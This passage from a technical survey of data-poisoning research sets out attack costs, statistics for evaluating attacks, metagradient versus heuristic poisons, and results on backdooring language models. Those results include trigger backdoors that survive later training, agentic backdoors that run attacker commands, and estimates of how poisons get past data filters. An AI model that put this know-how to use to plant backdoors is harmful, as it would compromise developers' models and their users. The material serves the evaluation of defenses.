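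In a targeted attack, every target needs its own poisons. If crafting one set takes $c$ training-run equivalents, the evaluation takes $n(c+m)$. By the earlier estimates, $c$ is 1 to 1.5 for gradient matching, 37 to 45 for MetaPoison, and 600 to 700 for 100 steps with exact metagradients. The totals below exclude training the clean network that gradient matching starts from, because many targets can share it.

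| Evaluation | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, 8 victims each | 90–95 | 450–530 | 6,100–7,100 |
| 100 targets, 1 victim each | 200–250 | 3,800–4,600 | 60,000–70,000 |
| Two arms of 199 targets, 1 victim each | 800–1,000 | 15,000–18,000 | 240,000–280,000 |

The last row assumes that each arm needs its own poisons, as when an evaluator compares an ordinary attack with an adaptive one.

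For a fixed amount of computing, the most precise estimate of the average comes from training about

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

victims per target. With a correlation of 0.8, this means one victim for gradient matching, three for MetaPoison and 13 for the exact attack. When the poisons are expensive, extra victims add little to the bill, but they can't replace extra targets. An exact attack on ten targets with 13 victims each would take about 6,600 training runs and still leave a standard error of up to 14 points.

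This multiplication can make some attacks too slow to test. Xu and colleagues left Convex Polytope out of their experiments because one attack took more than an hour on a graphics card, compared with 40 seconds for feature collision and 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope. Their main experiment with gradient matching used 9,000 sets of poisons and 72,000 victims. Crafting that many sets with exact metagradients would take more than five million training runs.

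### What an average over targets hides

When a defense lowers an attack's average success rate to 20%, the attack may succeed one time in five on every target, or it may always succeed on a fifth of the targets and never on the rest. Training one victim model per target is often the least compute-intensive way to measure the average, but it can't distinguish these two cases.

Training eight victim models per target gives only a rough estimate of the poison's success rate. If the true rate were 20% for every target, the poison would still fail in all eight runs for about 17 in 100 targets, which would then look immune. An evaluator who uses the attack's own results to pick the hardest targets will therefore include some that looked hard only by chance.

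Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting difficulty from clean networks alone. Their score, ergodic prediction accuracy, is how often those networks classify the target correctly across all training epochs. They hypothesize that an image whose label keeps changing during training lies near a boundary between classes, where a few poisons can push it across. In a test on three car images with scores of 0.999, 0.68 and 0.03, gradient matching succeeded 22%, 90% and 99% of the time, respectively. Confidence at the end of training does not work as a substitute for the score. In one test, two groups of airplanes both ended with confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with the higher score and 91% on the group with the lower score.

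The score doesn't measure which wrong label is easiest to produce. To estimate that, Xu and colleagues start with a clean network and measure how large a single gradient step toward the attacker's label must be before the network gives that label. Testing all nine wrong labels takes about a second. On average, attacks were easier for labels that required smaller steps, but for horses the order was reversed.

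Most of this evidence compares the 50 highest-scoring images in each class with the 50 lowest-scoring. On 200 random airplanes, the correlation between the score and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so the score explained about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51. The method seems useful for finding very hard and very easy targets, but not for ranking ordinary ones.

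It takes 100 clean training runs for the whole dataset, less than a fifth of the compute needed for one exact attack. The same networks also show how often each target receives the attacker's label without any poison, which every evaluation needs as a baseline.

Xu and colleagues advise reporting success on the hardest targets, which is a sensible test of an attack. But the worst case for a defense is an easy target, because an attacker who can choose among many targets will choose an easy one. Evaluators of defenses should therefore also report attack success on the easiest targets, which they can find with the same score.

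### Getting more from each run

Using the same targets in both arms of a comparison removes much of the effect of variation between targets. With one victim per target, this multiplies the number of targets needed by roughly $1-\rho r$, where $r$ is the correlation between a target's success probabilities in the two arms. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.9, an evaluator needs about 56 targets instead of 199.

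Reusing random seeds helps much less. Jordan repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen and confirmed that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce the full variation between runs, if training lasts long enough. A defense or a new set of poisons changes much more than one bit, so two runs with the same seed soon have little in common.

An evaluator can also record how close each attack came to succeeding. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares training runs by their logit gap, a continuous output that the network thresholds to make a decision. For a targeted attack, the corresponding quantity is the margin, which is the score of the attacker's label minus the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds when the margin is positive.

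Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both arms. Success rates of 10% and 20% then correspond to average margins 1.28 and 0.84 standard deviations below zero. If $\mu$ is the difference in standard deviations, the number of trials per arm is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\mu^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\mu^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.44$, this gives 82 trials instead of 199. Continuous outcomes can also show an effect when almost every attack fails. In a test by Xu and colleagues on a pretrained network, feature collision succeeded on only 1.2% of hard targets but raised the network's average confidence in the attacker's label by four percentage points. The evaluator should still report the success rate, because the average margin can rise without any run crossing zero.

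Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, define the influence of training data in a similar way. They ask how easily someone who sees the loss on a test input could tell whether a set of examples was in the training data. If a test has a false alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, the influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two normal distributions with equal spread, this is the same $\mu$ as in the sample-size formula, so influence under this definition directly determines how many runs it takes to see an effect.

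An average can hide the difference between a reliable effect and a rare one. Panda and colleagues imagine two training examples with the same average effect: removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing the second raises it by 1%, but only in a tenth of runs. Someone who trains once will probably notice only the first effect, but removing the second example helps more if they train many times and keep the best model.

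Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the examples. f-INE estimates it from one run, plus an auxiliary model trained alongside to reduce correlations between measurements. At many points in training, it compares the test input's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one with the examples and one without. It treats the results as samples from the two distributions.

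Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on data that included 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden. On average over three training runs, f-INE placed more than 60% of the biased instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, an older method that averages gradient similarities. Its scores also varied less between runs. This makes f-INE a promising way to find poisons that influence the model, but because it takes its measurements along one run, an evaluator still has to retrain victim models with new seeds to learn how often an attack succeeds.

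Stopping rules save runs when the answer becomes clear early. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an attack succeeds 10% or 20% of the time, accepting a 5% chance of wrongly choosing 20% and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing 10%. A fixed design needs about 69 independent trials. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the evaluator keeps a running score, adding $\ln 2 = 0.69$ after each success and subtracting 0.12 after each failure. They stop and choose 20% if the score reaches 2.77, or 10% if it falls to −1.56. The test takes 40 to 50 trials on average.

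The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing any results. Someone who instead runs an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist.

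## Do exact attacks succeed where the shortcuts failed?

Huang and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper introducing MetaPoison that solving the bilevel problem directly was generally thought intractable for deep networks. Five years later, Engstrom and colleagues solved it directly for a small image classifier, using full metagradients. They chose an indiscriminate attack, the type on which the shortcuts had done worst.

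An exact attack that altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) reduced the trained network's accuracy on clean test images from 92% to 78%. Gradient Canceling, the best earlier attack, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same limits on pixel values.

The poisons were optimized against a metasmooth training procedure, so it was possible that only smooth training was vulnerable. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on the same poisons in the ordinary way, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This was nearly three quarters of the damage seen under metasmooth training, although the search had never differentiated through ordinary training. An attack optimized for ordinary training might do more damage, if the gradients through that training were usable.

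### Aiming at a bad model

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) develops Gradient Canceling from an attack by Koh and colleagues that first picks a bad model and then solves for poisons that would produce it. To get the bad model, the attacker changes a trained network's weights directly, within a size limit, until its accuracy drops. The attacker can't install the resulting weights, $\theta^\dagger$, in the victim's network, so they look for poisons that would make training stop there.

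Training stops where the gradient is zero. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the clean data, $g_p$ the average gradient of the poisons, and $b$ the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. The attacker minimizes

$$\tfrac12 \,\big\| g_c(\theta^\dagger) + b \, g_p(\delta, \theta^\dagger) \big\|^2.$$

If this reaches zero, the poison gradient exactly cancels the clean gradient at $\theta^\dagger$. Gradient matching instead uses the weights of a clean network and copies only the direction of a gradient. Here the length matters too, because a poison gradient that is too short leaves some of the clean gradient in place.

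The search involves no training. Lu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 rounds, each of which processes only the poisons. With a 3% budget, the search processes as many images as 30 passes over the clean data. Including the second differentiation, it takes about as much computation as 60 to 90 epochs of ordinary training.

Some bad models are out of reach however well the attacker searches. For logistic regression with two classes, multiply the stopping condition by the target weights $w$:

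$$\langle w, g_c \rangle + b\,\langle w, g_p \rangle = 0.$$

A poison with margin $t$ (its score for the label it carries) contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$ to the second inner product. This is never below about $-0.28$, whatever the poison looks like. The attacker therefore needs

$$b \ge \frac{\langle w, g_c \rangle}{0.28}.$$

If $\langle w, g_c \rangle$ is 0.14, for example, the attacker needs at least half as many poisons as clean examples. Lu and colleagues derived a similar necessary condition for deep networks from the networks' last layer.

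### Why Gradient Canceling had looked stronger

In their own tests, Lu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that reached 94.95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. They compared Gradient Canceling with gradient matching, adapted to this goal, and with TGDA, an attack they had published the year before. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost:

| Poisons added, relative to clean data | Gradient Canceling | TGDA | Gradient matching |
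|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 18.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |

They concluded that "existing data poisoning attacks are under-optimized". Engstrom and colleagues' experiment suggests that the same was true of Gradient Canceling.

A loss of 13.7 points is about what the exact attack caused, so the fall to less than one point needs explaining. The standard version of Gradient Canceling can use pixel values outside the range found in clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisons to that range on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the damage at a 3% budget fell by between 39% and 51%, depending on the model. Clipping could matter more on CIFAR-10, but a 51% reduction would still leave about seven points.

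Another difference is that Lu and colleagues added poisons to the clean data, while Engstrom and colleagues altered images already in it. This probably matters little, because on MNIST, replacing clean examples did only very slightly more damage than adding poisons.

The choice of target model probably matters more. Lu and colleagues calculated that producing the ResNet-18 target would take 1.29 poisons for every clean image, using a two-class formula that they found more predictive than the strict bound for ten classes. The strict bound is about a quarter as large, which is still ten times the 3% budget. The attacker was therefore optimizing poisons for a model they could not produce, and the damage came from whatever model the training produced instead. In one test on logistic regression, halving the target's weights left its accuracy unchanged but made it easier to reach, and the accuracy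 lost to the attack at a 3% budget rose from 23 points to 44. Since such a simple change helped this much, the original attack was probably not close to optimal.

An attacker with metagradients doesn't need a target model. Each step lowers the accuracy of a model trained on the current poisons, so the search covers only models the attacker can produce within the budget. The search also accounts for the path that training takes. This matters because a deep network has many points where the gradient is zero, and canceling the gradient at one of them does not make training end there.

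These differences also make it hard to say how much of the gap comes from gradient accuracy. The two attacks differ in their objectives as well as their gradients, and researchers usually tune a new attack more carefully than the baselines. A cleaner test would keep the exact attack's objective, search and random seeds, and shorten only its horizon. Tang and colleagues came closer to this design in a test on recommender systems, where a five-step horizon lost about a third of the effect, but their model was much smaller.

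### A small victim without a defense

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that ten approximately optimized poisons hardly affected a convolutional network, and suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to this kind of poisoning. The metagradient result is strong evidence against deep networks being resilient to small poisoning budgets in general. They had looked robust at least partly because the attacks were weak.

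It is less informative about large models, because the victim was a small network. The victim also trained for only 12 epochs, which made the attack practical. At six or seven training runs per step, 100 steps take as much computing as 7,200 to 8,400 epochs of training, about the same as the published counts for MetaPoison. Against a victim that trains for 200 epochs, the same search would take 120,000 to 140,000 epochs. Longer training also gives the recursion more steps in which to become unstable, and nobody knows whether the damage would grow or shrink.

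The victim also had no defense, and Lu and colleagues' results show that a defense can reduce the damage. On MNIST, they tested Gradient Canceling against SEVER, the filter that removes examples with outlying gradients. At a 3% budget, SEVER cut the loss for a convolutional network from 9.6 points to 5.6. For clipped poisons, it cut the loss only from 5.9 points to 4.4, so the weaker poisons were also harder to filter out. The attacker had not optimized against SEVER in either case.

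They also tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the data among many models and combines their predictions by vote. With poisons equal to 0.8% of the clean data, the attack lowered an undefended convolutional network's accuracy by 2.8 points. The defense reduced that loss to 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on clean data by 3.6 points, so the undefended network was still more accurate under this attack. A stronger attack could reverse that result, so testing with weak poisons can lead evaluators to underrate a defense as well as overrate it.

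### The nearest test of a defended pipeline

No poisoning attack that uses the full metagradient against a defended pipeline seems to be widely known, though the method is recent and one may exist. The closest experiment comes from a privacy auditing paper, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025). Boglioni, Liu and colleagues optimized training images to leave a detectable trace in a model despite differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise.

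An auditor prepares 1,000 such images, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the training data. They then look at the finished model's loss on each canary and guess which ones it trained on. Good guesses prove that the privacy parameter $\epsilon$ is at least a certain size. The ideal canary has a low loss if it was in the training data and a high loss if it wasn't, so Boglioni and colleagues minimized

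$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{in}} L(\theta, z_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{out}} L(\theta, z_i)$$

by differentiating through complete training runs with REPLAY. They drew a new split, new starting weights and a new data order at every step.

However, they optimized the canaries on a small network with ordinary training, without differentiating through the defense, and then used them to audit a larger network with private training. For a CIFAR-10 model trained from scratch with a nominal $\epsilon$ of 8, the better of two auditing procedures gave a lower bound of 0.73 with the optimized canaries, compared with 0.41 for random training images. At a nominal $\epsilon$ of 1, where the noise is much stronger, this advantage disappeared, with bounds of 0.00 for the optimized canaries and 0.03 for the random images. An attack computed through the private training itself might have kept more of the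 advantage, or the noise might have erased all trace of the canaries.

A reviewer suggested an alternative that takes less computation, which Boglioni and colleagues call Gradient Max. It changes each image to make its loss gradient on a surrogate network as large as possible, without differentiating through training. Its canaries did better than the metagradient canaries on CIFAR-10, about as well on CIFAR-100, and worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of simple grayscale images.

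One possible reason is that private training clips long gradients. An image whose gradient always reaches the limit has as much influence as clipping allows, and the heuristic aims directly for long gradients. Ordinary training has no such limit, so an exact metagradient computed through it doesn't account for clipping. If this is right, the heuristic suited the defense better than the exact metagradient did.

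### Heuristics against linear classifiers

For some simple models, attackers can do without bilevel optimization altogether. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, attacked linear classifiers with a heuristic that never trains the victim model. The attacker looks for the point where examples of one class are most densely packed, and gives a poison at that point the label of another class. The density estimate is

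$$P(x_p \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|x_p - x_i\|^2}{h}\Big),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_{n_t}$ are the attacker's own examples of class $y_t$ and $h$ sets how far each one's influence extends. To make the search faster still, each poison is a weighted mixture of a few real images. The attacker then adjusts about 15 weights for a handwritten digit, instead of 784 pixels, or 30 weights instead of 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image.

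Cinà and colleagues compared this heuristic with two gradient attacks on the bilevel problem, one for support vector machines and one for logistic regression. The heuristic did about as much damage, and sometimes more when the victim was weakly regularized. It saved the most time on logistic regression models that distinguish horses from ships, where crafting 75 poisons took 7 seconds instead of 17,789 (almost five hours). For support vector machines on the same images, it took 6 seconds instead of 79.

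A heuristic can beat an attack with accurate gradients because even an accurate gradient gives only the direction of the next step, and the search can still end at a poor local maximum. Cinà and colleagues also formulate the bilevel problem for a single poison. In their two-dimensional illustration, the best place for one poison is far from the dense region where the heuristic puts it. The best place for one poison may not be the best when there are a hundred, so a search that adds them one at a time can do worse than a simple rule that places the whole set.

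The conditions also favored the heuristic. The training sets had only 300 or 400 images, the poisons made up as much as 20% of the data, and the attacker could assign wrong labels. A mislabeled point in the middle of a class harms a linear model, which can't fit the point and its neighbors separately. An attacker restricted to clean labels can't use this method, and a deep network could memorize many of the mislabeled points.

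The attack with the cruder gradient also did better on deep networks, where gradient matching beat MetaPoison. But neither attack used an exact gradient, so the result doesn't show that gradient matching would beat an attack that did.

### Too exact for one run

An exact gradient is exact only for the training run it was computed from, and the victim's run will use a different seed. Suppose a poison's effect is linear, and each seed's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all seeds share and a part of length 3 that is specific to that seed. The seed-specific parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. The attacker can move the poison by one unit.

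| Direction the attacker follows | Effect on the seed used | Effect on a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient for one seed | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Average over many seeds | 1 | 1 |
| Approximation at 60 degrees to the average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The exact gradient looks three times as strong as the average on the run where the attacker measures it, but is only a third as strong on the victim's run. A fairly poor approximation does better on the victim's run if its errors don't depend on the seed.

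This objection is a reason to average exact gradients rather than abandon them. Engstrom and colleagues drew a new seed at every step, and their poisons kept most of their effect when the training procedure changed, so the poisons had not merely exploited one run. The objection applies more strongly to an evaluator who saves computation by optimizing against a single fixed seed.

### When does the accuracy of the gradient matter?

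How much a perfect gradient would improve on the shortcuts seems to depend mostly on the attacker's goal. To mislabel one image, an attacker needs to move the decision boundary in one place, and gradient matching already does this for most targets. A perfect gradient could add only about ten points to a success rate of 90%. It would be more useful against the resistant targets that Xu and colleagues identified, where it could help show whether the images are hard to attack or the shortcut is failing. The shortcuts leave far more room for improvement when the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, which requires changing the network's behavior on thousands of images while most of the training data counteracts the change.

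Accuracy probably matters more when the budget is small, because the attacker can reach fewer bad models and has to find one of them. Lu and colleagues' results only partly support this. As the budget grew from 3% to 100%, the gap between Gradient Canceling and TGDA narrowed on the two residual networks they tested but widened on all three MNIST models.

Exact gradients help an attacker less when the attacker knows little about the victim. An exact gradient for the wrong architecture, or for a pipeline without the defense, can be less useful than a rough gradient for the right one. For example, the stealthy regression attacks by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues evaded several defenses with gradients from an undefended model, because the attack objective included the risk of detection.

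Exact gradients are most useful to evaluators who know the whole pipeline and want to measure how much damage a small poisoning budget can do. Evaluators who don't have the compute for an exact attack at full size can compare it with a shortcut on a smaller network and a short training run. The gap between the two attacks may change with scale, but if it is anything like the difference between one point and fourteen, stopping the shortcut is very weak evidence that a defense works.

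## Can optimized poisons be made for large language models?

An exact attack of 100 steps takes 600 to 700 times as much computing as one training run, whatever the size of the victim. As an illustration, take a language model with 13 billion parameters that trains on 260 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one run takes

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.6 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

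operations, and the attack takes about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. For comparison, Meta reported using $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A leading AI company could therefore afford one exact attack on a 13-billion-parameter model. It could not afford one on its own best model, because that would take as much computing as training the model more than 600 times.

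The attack would also be slow, since each step starts from the poison produced by the previous one. If 1,000 chips each sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, one training run would take 14 hours and the attack about a year. Storage is a smaller problem. With Adam, each saved training state takes 156 GB, so the 40 states that REPLAY keeps for a 10,000-step run would need about 6 TB.

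The shortcuts scale much better. Gradient matching needs only one trained model to work on, and an attacker can download one.

### From gradients back to words

Text is harder to optimize than images because it is discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can only replace a token with a different one. With a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, there are about $10^{1201}$ possible texts of 256 tokens.

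Attackers get around this by searching over mixtures of tokens. For each position $i$ in the text, they keep a probability $\pi_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and feed the network the average

$$\bar e_i = \sum_v \pi_{i,v}\, e_v,$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The probabilities can change smoothly, so the attack objective has a gradient. At the end, the attacker has to pick a real token for each position, and some of the effect may disappear because the mixture had a training gradient that no single token has.

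In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues combined this technique with gradient matching. During the search, they sampled from the probabilities so that each draw stayed close to a single token but remained differentiable. They updated each set of poisons 200 times, then scattered multiple copies of the finished texts through the training data. The victim models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch.

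With less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, the 1.4-billion-parameter model learned four secret responses so well that an unpoisoned model would have a $10^{-55}$ probability of matching it by chance. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. However, a response token counted as learned if it was among the model's top guesses, so the model did not necessarily produce the secret. Inserting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data also worked better than the optimized poisons, although the optimized poisons had the advantage of keeping the secret out of the data.

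Most of the computing went into training. Because the surrogates trained on more text than the victims, preparing an attack took at least twice as much computing as training a victim of the same size. The whole project took 2,000 GPU-hours.

### Small shifts from Infusion

The language experiments in *Infusion* used much smaller models and had weaker results. Rosser and colleagues first trained a model with 4.8 million parameters to encrypt text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. They then edited 100 training examples to try to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt, and repeated the last of its ten training epochs with the edited data. In one example, the edits raised the probability of the target shift more than that of any other wrong shift, but the model remained confident in the correct one.

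The attack tended to work best where the model already gave some probability to the target shift. Rosser and colleagues concluded that the attack mainly amplifies what a model has already learned. The test made continuous changes to the embeddings, which a real attacker could not post online. The attack was weak even with these changes, so the difficulty of converting them back into real tokens cannot be the only reason for its weakness.

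The second model had 8 million parameters and trained on simple children's stories. The attack aimed to make it predict one animal's name in place of another's, and this time the edits had to be real tokens. The attack changed about 19 tokens, or 10% of the text, in each of 100 stories, and the model then repeated its final 1,000 training steps. The target animal's probability rose more than those of eight other animals, but on average the model's top prediction changed at only 0.1% of the relevant positions.

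### Training a model to write the poisons

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used metagradients without mixing tokens. They had one language model write the training texts for another, so every text was made of real tokens from the start. After each batch, they computed how the result would have changed if each text had counted slightly more in training. They used these numbers as rewards in reinforcement learning, which gradually taught the first model to write more useful texts.

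The experiments had deliberately strange goals. In one, the writer paraphrased Wikipedia articles so that when GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on the paraphrases, the signs of its weight changes would form a scannable QR code. This took 200 rounds, each with about 98,000 paraphrases and differentiation through 96 training steps.

Thrush and colleagues compared horizons on a smaller version of the task, an image of the number 67 in 42 pixels. They trained writers with metagradients computed through 96, 8 or 1 training steps, keeping the total number of texts the same, and tested each writer on a 96-step run. Only a writer trained with the full 96 steps got every pixel right, and it needed a second attempt. They describe the relationship between horizon and performance across their tests as weak.

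The optimizer mattered more. The method failed when the calculation assumed plain gradient descent instead of Adam. With plain gradient descent and a single step, the reward is the inner product of the training gradient and the target gradient, which is gradient matching without the normalization. This suggests that poisons designed by gradient matching could be much weaker than necessary against language models, which are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimizer.

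Thrush and colleagues mention poisoning as a risk, but their experiments fall short of a realistic attack. Their writer model produced all of the data in the training runs it was optimizing, whereas a poisoner controls a tiny share. For a larger target model, Llama 3.2, they had enough compute to differentiate through only one training step.

### Fine-tuning is within reach

Fine-tuning runs can be short enough for an attacker to try hundreds of them. Muhamed and colleagues did this to search for good combinations of ready-made poisons. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisons fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisons they used.

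For three backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter model, randomly chosen poison sets succeeded 24% of the time on average. The best of 1,500 random sets averaged 56%. A search that used the same number of runs to train a predictor, then tested the sets the predictor ranked highest, reached 77%. An evaluator who tests only a few random sets could therefore miss most of the risk.

The poisons also depended heavily on one another. For one backdoor, the best set found by adding one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had no effect. This helps explain why influence scores, which rate each example separately, were a poor way to choose poisons. When Muhamed and colleagues let the attacker of a small model choose from 50,000 candidates instead of 900, the chosen sets had higher influence scores, but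 their success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

The search does not need access to the victim's weights. Muhamed and colleagues ran it on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service. After 200 runs, they had a set of two poisons that succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for an average random set and 46% for the best random one. This was an easy setting for the attacker because there were only 200 clean examples. In a test on the eight-billion-parameter model, doubling the clean data cut the attack's success rate to 0% when each update used the whole dataset, but some runs with ordinary small batches still had success rates of up to 71%.

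Attackers can also optimize the wording of fine-tuning examples. The method in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) can change the instruction, the context and the response together. All the paper's fine-tuning experiments ran on one server with eight consumer graphics cards. The main target models had seven or eight billion parameters, and a transfer test used a model with 70 billion.

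### What unoptimized poisons achieve in pretraining

The largest poisoning experiments in pretraining, where a model learns from huge amounts of web text, have used heuristic poisons. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and trained three models with different seeds in each setting.

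Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Previous work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. The experiments used only three seeds per setting, but the result held in all eight combinations of model size and amount of clean data.

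By the same rule of thumb, training all 72 models took about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. One exact attack on the 13-billion-parameter model would take around 50 times as many.

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behavior, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They found that the attack's success also depended on the number of poisons in two other tests. One used a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, and the other used fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests. In the language test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

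### Number or share?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a subtler goal with no trigger. Their poisons favored one company over a competitor, and they measured how often the model preferred statements that agreed. They set the poison as a share of the training tokens. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant far more poison for a larger model. Converting the shares into numbers of tokens gives close matches between models of very different sizes:

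| Poisoned tokens | Model size (parameters) | Share of training data | Shift toward the favored company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Here too, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect much better than their share does.

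*Phantom Transfer*, whose poisons never mention the target they promote, found the opposite in fine-tuning. 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. One possible explanation is that clean data rarely contains a particular trigger phrase or a comparison of two particular companies, so it does little to undo poisons that rely on them. If a poison instead works through a slight difference in ordinary wording, every clean example may weaken its effect.

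*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied how much worse a language model predicts clean text as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of its training data grows. If the loss is smooth and training reaches a minimum, the influence formula applies, and the weights move a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the increase in loss should be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

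Their training runs followed a power law, but the exponent was not a whole number. To explain this, they built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and a cutoff limits how much any single example counts. Raising the cutoff preserves more of it but gives the poisons more influence. The cutoff that best balances these effects can produce an exponent of $q/(q+2)$, where a larger $q$ means that extreme examples are rarer.

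The predicted damage from a small amount of poison depends heavily on the exponent. If an attacker has a hundredth as much poison, the square law predicts a ten-thousandth of the damage. With $q = 3$, the exponent is 0.6 and the predicted damage falls only by a factor of 16. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors or optimize their poisons, so their law describes typical data corruption, not the worst case.

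### Does the effect survive further training?

Developers usually train a pretrained model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this training removed most of the poison's effect, especially in the larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

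In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor could survive this second stage, and larger models were more vulnerable to it. When a trigger appeared, the agent could run a command chosen by the attacker.

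With the more effective of two triggers, the attack worked on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other trigger, it worked on only 10.5% for the largest model. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% result.

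The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. Clean instruction data may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in that data. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison, about 100 million tokens. When they reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the data, roughly the number of tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded.

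The writing style of the poisoned documents also mattered, with one style producing much stronger backdoors than another in most settings at the same share of poisoned documents. Neither style came from gradient optimization.

### Getting past the filters

These experiments put the poisons directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get them through the developer's data processing, which can remove poisons even if it wasn't designed to. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text posted as comments on public web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when text was extracted from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to target around 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data.

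Graf and colleagues consider that number achievable with automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect than 250 documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the web text they train on. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the less natural poisons, such as those meant to cause gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

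Existing optimized poisons would do badly against quality filters. The texts from *Winter Soldier* look like random words, and a public quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make them look natural. Because the classifier is a neural network, an attacker could add its score to the search objective without training more victim models, though more natural poisons might be weaker.

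*Phantom Transfer* avoids the problem by using a language model to write fluent, harmless-looking examples. The attack still worked against 11 defenses that filter or alter the data. One defense paraphrased every example, and another used a language model as a judge that was told how the attack worked and what its target was. Neither this judge nor a filter based on word frequencies caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples.

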